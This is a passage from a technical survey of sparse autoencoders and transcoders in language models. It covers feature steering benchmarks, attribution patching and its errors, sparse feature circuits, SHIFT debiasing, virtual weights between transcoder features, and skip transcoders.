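People usually choose features for steering because the features are interpretable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether interpretability predicts steering performance. They trained 90 autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, with five types of encoder and between about 50 and 820 active features per token. They measured interpretability much as O'Neill and colleagues did, by how well a language model's description of a feature predicts which new texts activate it. They scored steering following AxBench, using 100 features per autoencoder.

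The rank correlation between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and seemed to vanish among those with more than 500 active features. These figures compare whole autoencoders, so we can't tell from them whether the more interpretable of two features in the same dictionary steers better.

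Wang and colleagues also proposed another way to select features. They amplify a feature and measure the change in

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j,

where the sum runs over the k most likely next tokens. A feature with a large change in either direction makes the model's next-token distribution much sharper or much flatter. The measure takes no account of which tokens the feature promotes, so it only weeds out features that do very little.

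| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in C_k | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The averages work out to improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% over the output score, all below the 52.5% that Wang and colleagues report. Even these may be overestimates, because the group divided the ranked features into tiers, tested steering with them and kept the tier that steered best for each autoencoder.

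Wang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering score due to selection, and concluded that interpretability does not matter for the most effective features. But they did not correlate interpretability with the steering score after selection. An autoencoder that steers well from the start has less room to improve in percentage terms, so the result is compatible with interpretable autoencoders still being somewhat better for steering after selection.

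### Strength and fluency

In AxBench, increasing the steering strength lowered the instruction-following grade for every steering method. As strength increased, the grade for containing the concept mostly kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell. The overall score is zero if any grade is zero, so the best strength is a compromise. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

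The damage has at least two sources. Normalisation shrinks everything else in the activation vector as the added vector grows, as described in the previous section. The model also starts to produce the favoured tokens where they make no sense. With the "hair" feature at high strength, it wrote "hair" over and over. Such text would score well on a count of favoured tokens, so Arad and colleagues discarded strengths that produced more than three of them on average. From the remaining strengths, they chose the one with the highest ratio of favoured tokens to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model.

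A strength that suits one prompt can be wrong for another, even if steering has the same effect on the logits in both. Suppose each unit of strength raises the logit of "hair" by 1, and only one other token competes with it. "Hair" starts 3 below its competitor on a prompt about a portrait and 9 below on a prompt about tax law. A strength of 4 gives "hair" a probability of 0.73 on the portrait prompt but only 0.007 on the tax prompt. A strength of 10 gives it 0.73 on the tax prompt but 0.999 on the portrait prompt, where the model can then write almost nothing else.

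AxBench did not adapt the steering strength to the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen state that it also used the same strength for all features, and they present choosing one for each feature as a correction. But in the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. Choosing a strength for each feature therefore probably doesn't explain why Jørgensen and Hansen got better scores, although they did test more strengths on more instructions.

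A controller can instead decide at each prompt whether to intervene. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews several such methods. One motivation is that constantly amplifying a refusal feature to make the model turn down harmful requests can impair unrelated abilities. A controller avoids this damage on prompts where the intervention is unwanted. It doesn't improve the steering direction, so comparing a method that uses a controller with one that always intervenes doesn't show which has the better steering vector.

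### The same edit in different contexts

The toy example assumed that steering always changes the logits in the same way. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this assumption using Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context, they ran the later layers on the autoencoder's reconstruction with and without the feature, then took the difference between the two sets of logits. Removing the feature changes the activation vector by −z_i d_i, which has the same direction in every context, so any variation in the direction of the logit change comes from the later layers.

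They scale each logit change to length 1, giving a unit vector v_a for each context a, and average the dot products v_a · v_b over all pairs of different contexts. An average near 1 means that removing the feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction in every context, though the size of the change can vary. If the average is low, they check for other patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but point in opposite directions, or effects that span a few dimensions.

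The experiments used three autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. One group of features came from a task about facts, in which swapping the features' values between prompts should change a city's country but not its language or continent. Of the 10,632 features with enough contexts, only 25 had a single consistent direction. Depending on the autoencoder, another 14% to 36% had effects confined to a few dimensions. Nearly all the others had diffuse effects or fitted no pattern.

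The other group of features came from tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence and copying the word that followed it. In one autoencoder, ablating nine of these features together reduced accuracy on a labelling task from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. Yet only three of 239 cases across the tasks and autoencoders had a consistent direction. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits.

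The share of features that can steer may be higher than one in several hundred. The factual group contains up to 12,900 features from a single autoencoder, and many of them probably have little to do with countries. A steering effect can also keep the same meaning while changing different logits at different positions. For example, a model that steers every conversation towards a bridge has to produce "Golden" at one position and "the" at another. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their ordinary activations, while steering adds much larger amounts, often where the feature was inactive. Very strong steering may well have more uniform effects, since the added vector dominates the activation whatever the prompt, but at that strength the model tends to repeat itself.

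The experiment shows that the same change to the activation vector rarely produces the same change in the output, at least in this layer of this model. A nonlinear decoder would not remove this variation, because it arises after the decoding step.

### The direction itself

ReFT-r1 steers the same way an autoencoder feature does, by adding a multiple of one fixed vector at the same layer, yet it averaged 0.543 in AxBench against 0.165 for the autoencoders. The difference must therefore come from the vector each method adds. For an autoencoder, that vector depends on both the choice of feature and how well the autoencoder learned the feature's direction.

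ReFT-r1 has an advantage here because its vector is trained to make the model produce the concept, while an autoencoder's d_i is trained only to reconstruct activations. The best vector for reconstruction may not be the best for steering. Wu and colleagues cite work by Chalnev and colleagues that designs steering vectors to target chosen autoencoder features. The features specify the desired change, and the steering vector can differ from d_i.

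Reading directions do not seem to work better for steering. In AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the decoder vectors. This fits the usual practice of steering with d_i instead of w_i.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report a more direct comparison on CLaS-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A difference-in-means vector computed from the raw activations scored 84.5, and one computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The raw vector was applied at layer 20 and the autoencoder vector at layer 25, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the gap can't be attributed to the autoencoder alone. If both vectors had used the same layer and the autoencoder vector had included all features, they would differ only by reconstruction error, and a gap this large would suggest that the dictionary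 misses much of what distinguishes the languages.

Testing decoder directions separately from the choice of features requires selecting features that have accurate labels and real effects on the output, then comparing each d_i with a trained vector for the same concept, with both strengths tuned in the same way. Arad and colleagues come closest to this. Their filtered features scored 0.08 below ReFT-r1 at one layer and 0.07 above it at the other, which suggests that most of the gap in AxBench came from the choice of features and not from their decoder vectors. Running ReFT-r1 on only the concepts that passed the filter would test that explanation.

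## Tracing the effects of autoencoder features through the model

Editing a feature and running the model shows the feature's total effect on the output, but not how that effect passes through the model, and each feature needs a separate run. Because a feature always adds the same vector d_i, researchers can compute part of its effect from the weights alone and estimate the rest for all features at once.

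### The direct effect on the output

A feature's contribution z_i d_i to the residual stream stays in the running sum up to the last layer, although later sublayers may add vectors that cancel it. The model then normalises the final sum and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U to get the logits. If P is the matrix that subtracts the mean and s is the standard deviation that normalisation divides by, feature i directly contributes

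(z_i / s) U P d_i

to the logits. The vector U P d_i has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. These entries are the feature's logit weights, and they are the same for every input. For example, if a token's logit weight is 0.6, z_i is 5 and s is 2, the feature adds 1.5 to the token's logit. Compared with a token whose logit weight is zero, the token's odds rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5.

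The formula treats s as a constant, although ablating the feature changes s and so slightly rescales all the other contributions.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues calculated logit weights for the features of their one-layer model. They had trained the autoencoder on the outputs of the MLP's neurons, so d_i is first multiplied by the MLP's output matrix W_2, giving the logit weights U P W_2 d_i. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they shifted each feature's weights to make the median zero.

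Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. The feature's logit weights are close to zero for most tokens, but a small, separate group of tokens has far higher weights, and these seem to be Arabic characters and pieces of them. The tokeniser often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature is typically active only on the second. The tokens it promotes most include two that often form the first half of an Arabic character, which is what should come next in Arabic text.

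Logit weights can exaggerate a feature's role. They may be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations, or the feature may be active only where other features make the same tokens very unlikely. The fixed normalisation scale may also be a poor approximation. However, the ablation and pinning experiments described earlier confirmed that this feature promotes Arabic text. Ablation had a larger effect where the feature was more active, and the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

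Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a second model that differed only in its random seed. The activations of the best-matching feature correlated at 0.91 with those of the original feature. Both features had high logit weights for Arabic tokens, but their weights near zero were largely unrelated. They suspect that these small weights come from interference, in which case the weights have no meaning of their own.

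A feature's effects are easiest to trace in a one-layer model, because only normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after the MLP. Apart from the change in s, the feature's direct effect is its total effect, and doubling z_i doubles it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this simple structure also makes linear features more likely in their model, so their results may not carry over to deeper models.

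### Attribution patching

In a deeper model, later attention and MLP sublayers also read d_i and add outputs that depend on it. Logit weights don't include these outputs. This omission may help explain why Arad and colleagues found that amplifying features in early layers rarely made the model produce the tokens that the features' decoder vectors seem to promote.

Attribution patching estimates the total effect along all routes. Let m be the quantity of interest, such as log P("are") − log P("is"), and let g be the gradient of m with respect to x, which lists how fast m changes with each entry of x. Changing feature i from z_i to c changes x by exactly (c − z_i) d_i, so to a first approximation

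change in m ≈ (c − z_i)(g · d_i).

A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives g at every layer and position. Each feature then needs only a dot product. If c comes from a second prompt, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders for every sublayer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Together these contain roughly 600,000 features, so running the model separately for each one would have been slow even at this size.

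For example, take the two features from the table of edits, with d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), z = (2, 1) and e = (0.1, −0.1), and suppose g = (0.5, −1). The estimated effect of ablating feature 1 is −2 × 0.5 = −1. For feature 2, g · d_2 is −0.5, so the estimate is +0.5. Removing the error has an estimated effect of −g · e = −0.15. The three estimates sum to −0.65, the same as the estimate for removing the whole vector x = (2.7, 0.7). The sums always match because x is the sum of its parts and the estimate is linear in x. If b is not zero, it needs a term too.

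Software computes e as x − x̂. Raising z_i therefore raises x̂ and lowers e by the same amount, so the feature's gradient comes out as zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating e as a constant when they compute feature gradients.

Attribution patching can also be used with a nonlinear decoder, because a backward pass can go through it. But the direction of a feature's contribution would then vary with the input, the estimates would generally no longer be additive, and the decoder's curvature would make them less accurate.

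### When the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the edit. Suppose m is the output of a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 that receives only feature i, so m = ReLU(z_i − 1). Ablating the feature when z_i = 2 lowers m from 1 to 0, but the gradient there is 1, so the estimated change is −2 instead of −1. Patching the feature from 0.5 to 3 raises m from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 0.5 is 0, so the estimated change is 0.

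Attention can hide effects in the same way. *AtP* (2024) identifies two situations where attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, where a position already gets nearly all or almost none of the attention. Suppose a position has an attention weight of 0.001. If an edit raises its attention score by 8, the weight rises to about 0.75, but a linear estimate gives only 0.009. To correct this, *AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after them.

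These errors matter more in some cases than in others. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for features and error terms, except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where they were too low. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) tested the method on connections between model components and found only a weak relation to exact patching (R² = 0.27), with estimates averaging about double the exact values. In π0.5, the robot-control network, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and measured effects. Attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a type of input change whose measured effect was negative.

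Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the old and new values:

change in m ≈ (c − z_i) × average of (g_k · d_i),

where g_k is the gradient at the k-th point. Marks and colleagues use ten points. In the ReLU example, ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 1.8 include four where the gradient is 1, so the estimate for ablation is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, much closer to −1. For patching from 0.5 to 3, the same procedure gives 2, which is exactly right. The cost grows with the number of points, and also with the model's depth, because features that influence each other need separate calculations.

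Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the cost of integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters. They propose adding the next term of the Taylor series instead. For an autoencoder feature, this term is

½ (c − z_i)² d_iᵀ H d_i,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to x. The linear decoder contributes nothing to it, since x changes along a straight line, so all the curvature comes from later layers. Computing the term for one component costs about three times as much as a backward pass. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those where the extra term is large compared with the original estimate. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

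They tested whole components such as attention heads, and left measuring how much curvature an autoencoder's encoder adds to future work. The correction also assumes that m is smooth. It has no effect in the ReLU example, because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead runs exact patching on a few components and uses the observed errors to adjust the other estimates.

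### Sparse feature circuits

A circuit is a part of the model that accounts for some behaviour. Marks and colleagues built circuits out of autoencoder features, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For this pair, m measures the model's preference for one verb form over another. Each node in a circuit is a feature or an error term at one place in the model. They scored nodes with integrated gradients, averaged the scores over many pairs, and kept the nodes that scored above a threshold.

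An edge connects an earlier node u to a later node v, and its score is

(change in u) × (change in v per unit of u) × (change in m per unit of v).

If u changes by 2, each unit increase in u raises v by 0.5, and each unit increase in v raises m by 0.3, then the edge from u to v scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. For an edge between successive points of the residual stream, part of the effect passes through the attention and MLP nodes between them. Marks and colleagues subtract that part because other edges already account for it.

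The method includes the error terms, so it does not assume that the autoencoders are complete. However, each error node is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. In Pythia-70M, the errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

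where M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node at its average. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 3 for C, the faithfulness is 0.5. They measure completeness as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, so the ideal value is 0. A circuit can be faithful without being complete if the model has a second mechanism for the same task.

In the conference version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance, whereas accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Ablating only a few nodes of a feature circuit destroyed performance, even with all the error terms left in place.

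The tests behind these numbers cover only the last two-thirds of each circuit, because the early nodes often respond to specific words that do not recur in the test sentences. Removing the error terms of the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable features were not enough by themselves. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation vector, even where no nonlinearity acts on it, which makes neurons a weak baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims in its title that neuron circuits are sparse too, so how much features improve on neurons is disputed.

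A circuit small enough to read is much less faithful. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", Marks and colleagues examined a Pythia circuit with 86 nodes and a Gemma circuit with 223, and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Both circuits contain features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Other features detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb.

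*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaces the thresholds with a learned mask that keeps or removes each feature. It uses autoencoders only in the residual stream at some layers, and reports much better circuits than those found by thresholding attribution patching or integrated gradients scores. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. But a mask trained to preserve an output might select features that are sufficient to produce it but that the model doesn't normally rely on, so high faithfulness is weaker evidence that the model uses the circuit when the mask was trained for faithfulness.

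### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change what a classifier relies on. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. Their method, SHIFT, is to find the features that affect the classifier's accuracy, have a person judge which are irrelevant to the task, and ablate those. They judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, mostly because they related to gender.

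They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
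| 55 features ablated, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used balanced data. Ablating neurons worked much less well, even when balanced data guided the selection. Nearly all the neurons were impossible to interpret, so nobody could have selected them by hand.

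However, the task was too easy to show that autoencoders are necessary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* ablated only the 10 features from the autoencoder on the token embeddings, before the model has processed any context. This gave an accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Ablating the other 45 features instead gave 84% and 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts gave 93.7% and 89.2% with a classifier on an earlier layer, without any autoencoder.

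Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, and SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody knows what the problem is. But anyone could have guessed the problem in this test. A convincing test would need an unwanted cue that is hard to anticipate and is not carried by just a few words. The critique mentions promising follow-up work on more complex datasets, but describes those settings as fairly artificial too.

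### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

Gradients combine all the routes from a feature to the output. To follow a single route, it helps to know which parts of the model are linear. An attention sublayer consists of several heads. At position t, a head adds

Σ_s A_ts W_O W_V x_s,

where x_s is the normalised activation vector at position s, W_V and W_O are weight matrices, and A_ts is the attention weight, the share of its attention that position t gives to position s. The attention weights are nonlinear functions of the activations. But if we hold them fixed at their values for a given text, along with the normalisation scales, the head's output becomes a linear function of the activation vectors.

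For example, suppose feature i has activation 2 at position 3, the normalisation scale there is 4, and the attention weight from position 7 to position 3 is 0.25. The feature then adds 2 × 0.25 / 4 = 0.125 times the vector W_O W_V P d_i at position 7. The text affects only the factor 0.125, because the vector depends only on the model's weights. The same is true of a longer route through several heads, where the matrices multiply and so do the factors. In a transformer with attention but no MLPs, every route from a feature to the logits would therefore be linear.

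The calculation holds the attention weights fixed, so it omits any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that for patches that replace a whole activation vector, 90% of the effect remained when the attention weights were frozen. For directions that researchers had trained to have a desired effect, most of the effect outside the intended route passed through the attention weights. Freezing the weights may therefore be a good approximation for ordinary changes but a poor one for specially chosen ones. Attribution graphs, described in a later section, also use this approximation.

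### Why MLP sublayers block a weights-only account

Freezing the attention weights and normalisation scales does not make the MLP sublayers linear. Let p_k be the input weights of neuron k and q_k its output weights, and suppose a later feature j reads the MLP's output with encoder vector w_j. For a small change in feature i, ignoring normalisation, the change in feature j's pre-activation per unit of z_i is

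Σ_k (w_j · q_k) σ′_k (p_k · d_i),

where σ′_k is the slope of neuron k's activation function at its current input. The two dot products depend only on the weights, but σ′_k depends on the text. For a ReLU neuron, it is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not.

Suppose there are two ReLU neurons, and the product of the two dot products is 1 for neuron 1 and −1 for neuron 2. Feature i increases feature j's pre-activation on a text where only neuron 1 is active, decreases it where only neuron 2 is active, and has no effect where both or neither are active. The weights alone therefore do not determine even the sign of the connection. Averaging the gradient over many texts does not solve this, because a connection that is 1 on half of them and −1 on the other half averages to zero, which is wrong for every text.

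Even on a single text, the gradient is reliable only for changes too small to switch one of the neurons on or off.

A transcoder replaces the neurons with sparse features, so the weights alone can show how strongly one feature feeds into another. One could instead list every neuron's contribution separately, but the list would usually be long and hard to interpret.

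## Reading connections between transcoder features from the weights

On any given input, a ReLU transcoder reduces to a sum over its active features:

output = b + Σ_{active i} (w_i · x + β_i) d_i,

where β_i is feature i's encoder bias. Each feature is thus a gated unit, with one nonlinearity that switches it on or off and one fixed output vector. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses this form to present the transcoder as a way of splitting an MLP's weights into components, each with one vector for reading the input and one for writing the output.

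### Virtual weights

Take a feature i in the transcoder for one layer and a feature j in the transcoder for a later layer, at the same token position. The pre-activation of feature j is w_j · x + β_j, where x is the input to the later MLP. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, x is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers, so w_j · x splits into one term for each of them. The term for the earlier MLP is w_j · MLP(x′), where x′ is that MLP's own input. Since MLP(x′) is the transcoder's output plus the error e,

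w_j · MLP(x′) = w_j · b + Σ_i z_i (d_i · w_j) + w_j · e.

Feature i therefore adds z_i (d_i · w_j) to feature j's pre-activation, which is the central result of Dunefsky and colleagues. The activation z_i depends on the input, but the dot product d_i · w_j, called the virtual weight, depends only on the transcoders' weights. If the virtual weight is 0.3, feature i adds 1.5 when its activation is 5 and 0.6 when its activation is 2.

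Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates some later feature on one text, but not whether a feature for English surnames could do the same, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fails to. The virtual weights into the later feature cover every earlier feature, including those that are inactive on that text. But with 24,576 features per layer, as in the GPT-2 Small transcoders, each pair of layers has about 600 million virtual weights.

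The derivation involves two approximations. Dunefsky and colleagues drop the error term, which is reasonable only if the transcoder is accurate. They also treat normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which they measure on each text. This constant is a second input-dependent factor, but it is the same for every contribution to feature j at that position, so it doesn't affect their relative sizes.

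### Why a fixed weight is not a fixed effect

Suppose two earlier features, A and B, feed into a target feature whose encoder bias is zero. Feature A has activation 3 and a virtual weight of 0.4, and feature B has activation 2 and a virtual weight of −0.7. The target's pre-activation is

3 × 0.4 + 2 × (−0.7) = 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2,

so ReLU returns zero and the target stays off.

Ablating A lowers the pre-activation to −1.4, but the target was already off, so its activation stays at zero. Ablating B raises the pre-activation to 1.2 and switches the target on. On another text where A again has activation 3 but B is inactive, the target has activation 1.2, and ablating A switches it off. A's virtual weight is 0.4 on both texts, but its effect on the target is zero on the first and 1.2 on the second. We can read from the weights what a feature adds to a pre-activation, but we also need the other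 contributions to know whether it changes the target's activation.

In a TopK transcoder, one feature's effect on a target feature depends on even more features, because a feature with no connection to the target can still switch the target off by raising another feature's pre-activation enough to push the target out of the top k.

A virtual weight can also come from interference between overlapping directions, in which case it may connect features that are never active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a correction that uses data on which features are active together, but notes that the corrected weights then depend on the choice of dataset.

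### Attention heads and token embeddings

Features at different positions can only influence each other through attention. If we hold the attention weights fixed, as in the previous section, feature i at position s adds

A_ts z_i (w_j · W_O W_V d_i)

to the pre-activation of feature j at position t through one head. The factor in brackets again depends only on weights. One can also compute it by multiplying w_j by the transpose of W_O W_V, which gives a vector that acts like an encoder vector at position s. The same calculations then apply to this new vector, so one can follow a route back through several heads.

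Routes through other transcoder features work similarly. While an intermediate feature m is active, its activation rises one for one with its pre-activation, so feature i adds

z_i (d_i · w_m)(d_m · w_j)

to feature j through m. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one active feature and compute the contributions of all earlier features and heads. They keep the largest few, repeat the calculation for each of those, and merge the resulting routes into a graph. This search is greedy, so it can miss a route whose individual steps look unimportant.

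The routes eventually lead back to the token embeddings. The dot product of w_j with a token's embedding measures how strongly that token directly excites feature j. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these values for the whole vocabulary a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of surnames, mostly Polish ones.

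De-embeddings are less informative for later layers because they omit everything the model computes between the embedding and the feature. For a later feature, Dunefsky and colleagues therefore find the first-layer features with the largest virtual weights into it and read those features' de-embeddings. Logit weights are the equivalent for the model's output, showing how a feature directly affects each token's logit.

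### A transcoder is an MLP too

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small. They address the objection that a transcoder is itself an MLP, so its nonlinearity should be an obstacle too, like the original MLP's.

They answer that sparsity gives the transcoder an interpretable basis, and that the connections between its features are constant. If an earlier feature was the main cause of a later feature's activation on one text, we can largely expect it to activate that feature on other texts, unless features with negative connections are also active.

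Neurons also have constant connections, so this property is not an advantage of transcoder features over neurons. The output weights of a neuron in one layer have a fixed dot product with the input weights of a neuron in a later layer, by the same derivation. The connections that vary with the input are those between autoencoder features on either side of an MLP, and a transcoder avoids them by using its own hidden units as the features. Its advantages over the original neurons are that fewer of its units are active at a time and that people can hopefully say what each one means.

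Ge and colleagues describe the resulting graph as strictly linear. For a single text, each connection is linear if transcoders replace the model's MLPs and the attention weights are held fixed. But the features still contain ReLU gates, so an effect that passes through several features may not be linear.

In one of their circuits, positive and negative contributions work against each other, as in the example of A and B. The target feature is active inside square brackets, and the text has one pair of brackets nested inside another. The main positive contribution came from a feature for the opening bracket. It was 104% of the target's activation between the outer opening bracket and the inner pair, and 314% after the inner pair had closed, so the other contributions must have totaled −214% at that point. Most of the suppression came from a feature for the closing bracket.

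Ge and colleagues also compared two prompts that differ only in the order of two names, "When John and Mary went to the store" and "When Mary and John went to the store". In both, the model has to predict that John gives something to Mary. It uses the same attention heads for both prompts but different features. The model relies on a feature for a name that follows "and" when Mary's name comes second, and on a feature for the likely main topic of the text when her name comes first. An analysis of heads alone would have missed this difference. But the finding comes from single examples, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not generalise to other inputs, a problem that constant connections were supposed to help with.

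### Interpretability and accuracy

Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from an autoencoder, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The autoencoder was trained on the MLP's inputs, so both encoders read the same vectors. The two were closely matched in sparsity (44 and 48 active features per token) and in their effect on the model's loss. A rater saw the texts that most activated each feature, in shuffled order, without knowing whether the feature came from the transcoder or the autoencoder.

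| Rating | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

Chance could easily produce a difference of three features in samples of 50. The difference was larger for features that seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, which made up 16 of the autoencoder's interpretable features and six of the transcoder's. The remaining interpretable features, 22 for the autoencoder and 35 for the transcoder, depend on context.

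To measure accuracy, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one MLP's output with the transcoder's output, or with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. They tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, with several sparsity penalties for each. Transcoders matched or beat autoencoders with similar numbers of active features in all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned autoencoders might have done equally well.

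### Explaining a feature without seeing its texts

If virtual weights describe what a feature responds to, researchers should be able to identify the feature without seeing any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this for nine features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They could look at activations, circuits and de-embeddings, but not the tokens in the prompts. For most of the features, they also didn't allow themselves to check which first-layer features were active, since those often reveal the tokens.

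One feature's circuit led back to first-layer features for semicolons at the current position and for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis at earlier positions. This suggested that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the texts that activated it most confirmed this.

The researchers count two of their guesses as failures and most of the rest as successes. They expected one feature to respond to "biology" as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. They misidentified another whose circuits spread over many attention heads, whose contributions they generally found harder to interpret. Guessing what a feature responds to before seeing its texts is a stricter test than explaining it afterwards, when it is easy to notice only the connections that fit. However, nine cases are too few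 to estimate a success rate, and the researchers themselves judged whether each guess was close enough.

### The greater-than circuit

The most detailed case study uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 Small has to continue with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had already found that the layer 10 MLP is important for this task. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form and selected the layer 10 transcoder features whose activations varied most across them.

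They then traced the features back through an attention head in layer 9 to the first layer, using only the weights. The first-layer features with the strongest connections had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. This is striking because only 100 of the vocabulary's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The three layer 10 features that varied most respond to years in a certain range and promote later ones. The MLP may therefore make the comparison using a few overlapping ranges.

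To compare features with neurons, they kept only the k features or k neurons that varied most and set the rest to zero. They scored the model by the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. When k was below 24, the features did better than the neurons. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which promotes all two-digit numbers about equally, and improved again when they removed it. A few features recovered most of the original model's performance, but even the full transcoder did not recover all of it.

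Setting units to zero probably favours the transcoder here. With all its features off, the transcoder still outputs b, which is a typical MLP output. An MLP with all its neurons off outputs only its output bias, which can be far from anything the later layers normally receive. Setting neurons to their average values would have been a fairer baseline.

### Skip transcoders

A transcoder with k active features has a limitation that the original MLP lacks. As long as the same features stay active, a small change in x changes the output by

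Σ_{active i} d_i (w_i · change in x).

When k features are active, a transcoder's response to small changes in its input is a linear map of rank at most k. In Pythia-160M, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, a transcoder with 32 active features does not respond to small changes along at least 736 of 768 independent directions. The MLP's own response usually has a much higher rank.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path from input to output:

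output = b + Σ_i z_i d_i + W_skip x.

The matrix W_skip can have full rank, so it can compute the roughly linear part of the MLP while the features account for the rest. They compared these skip transcoders with ordinary TopK transcoders and with autoencoders for the MLP's output. In the table, the interpretability score is the accuracy with which a language model judges, from a feature's description, whether the highlighted tokens in a text activate the feature. The loss increase is how much the original model's loss rises when the trained dictionary's output replaces the MLP's.

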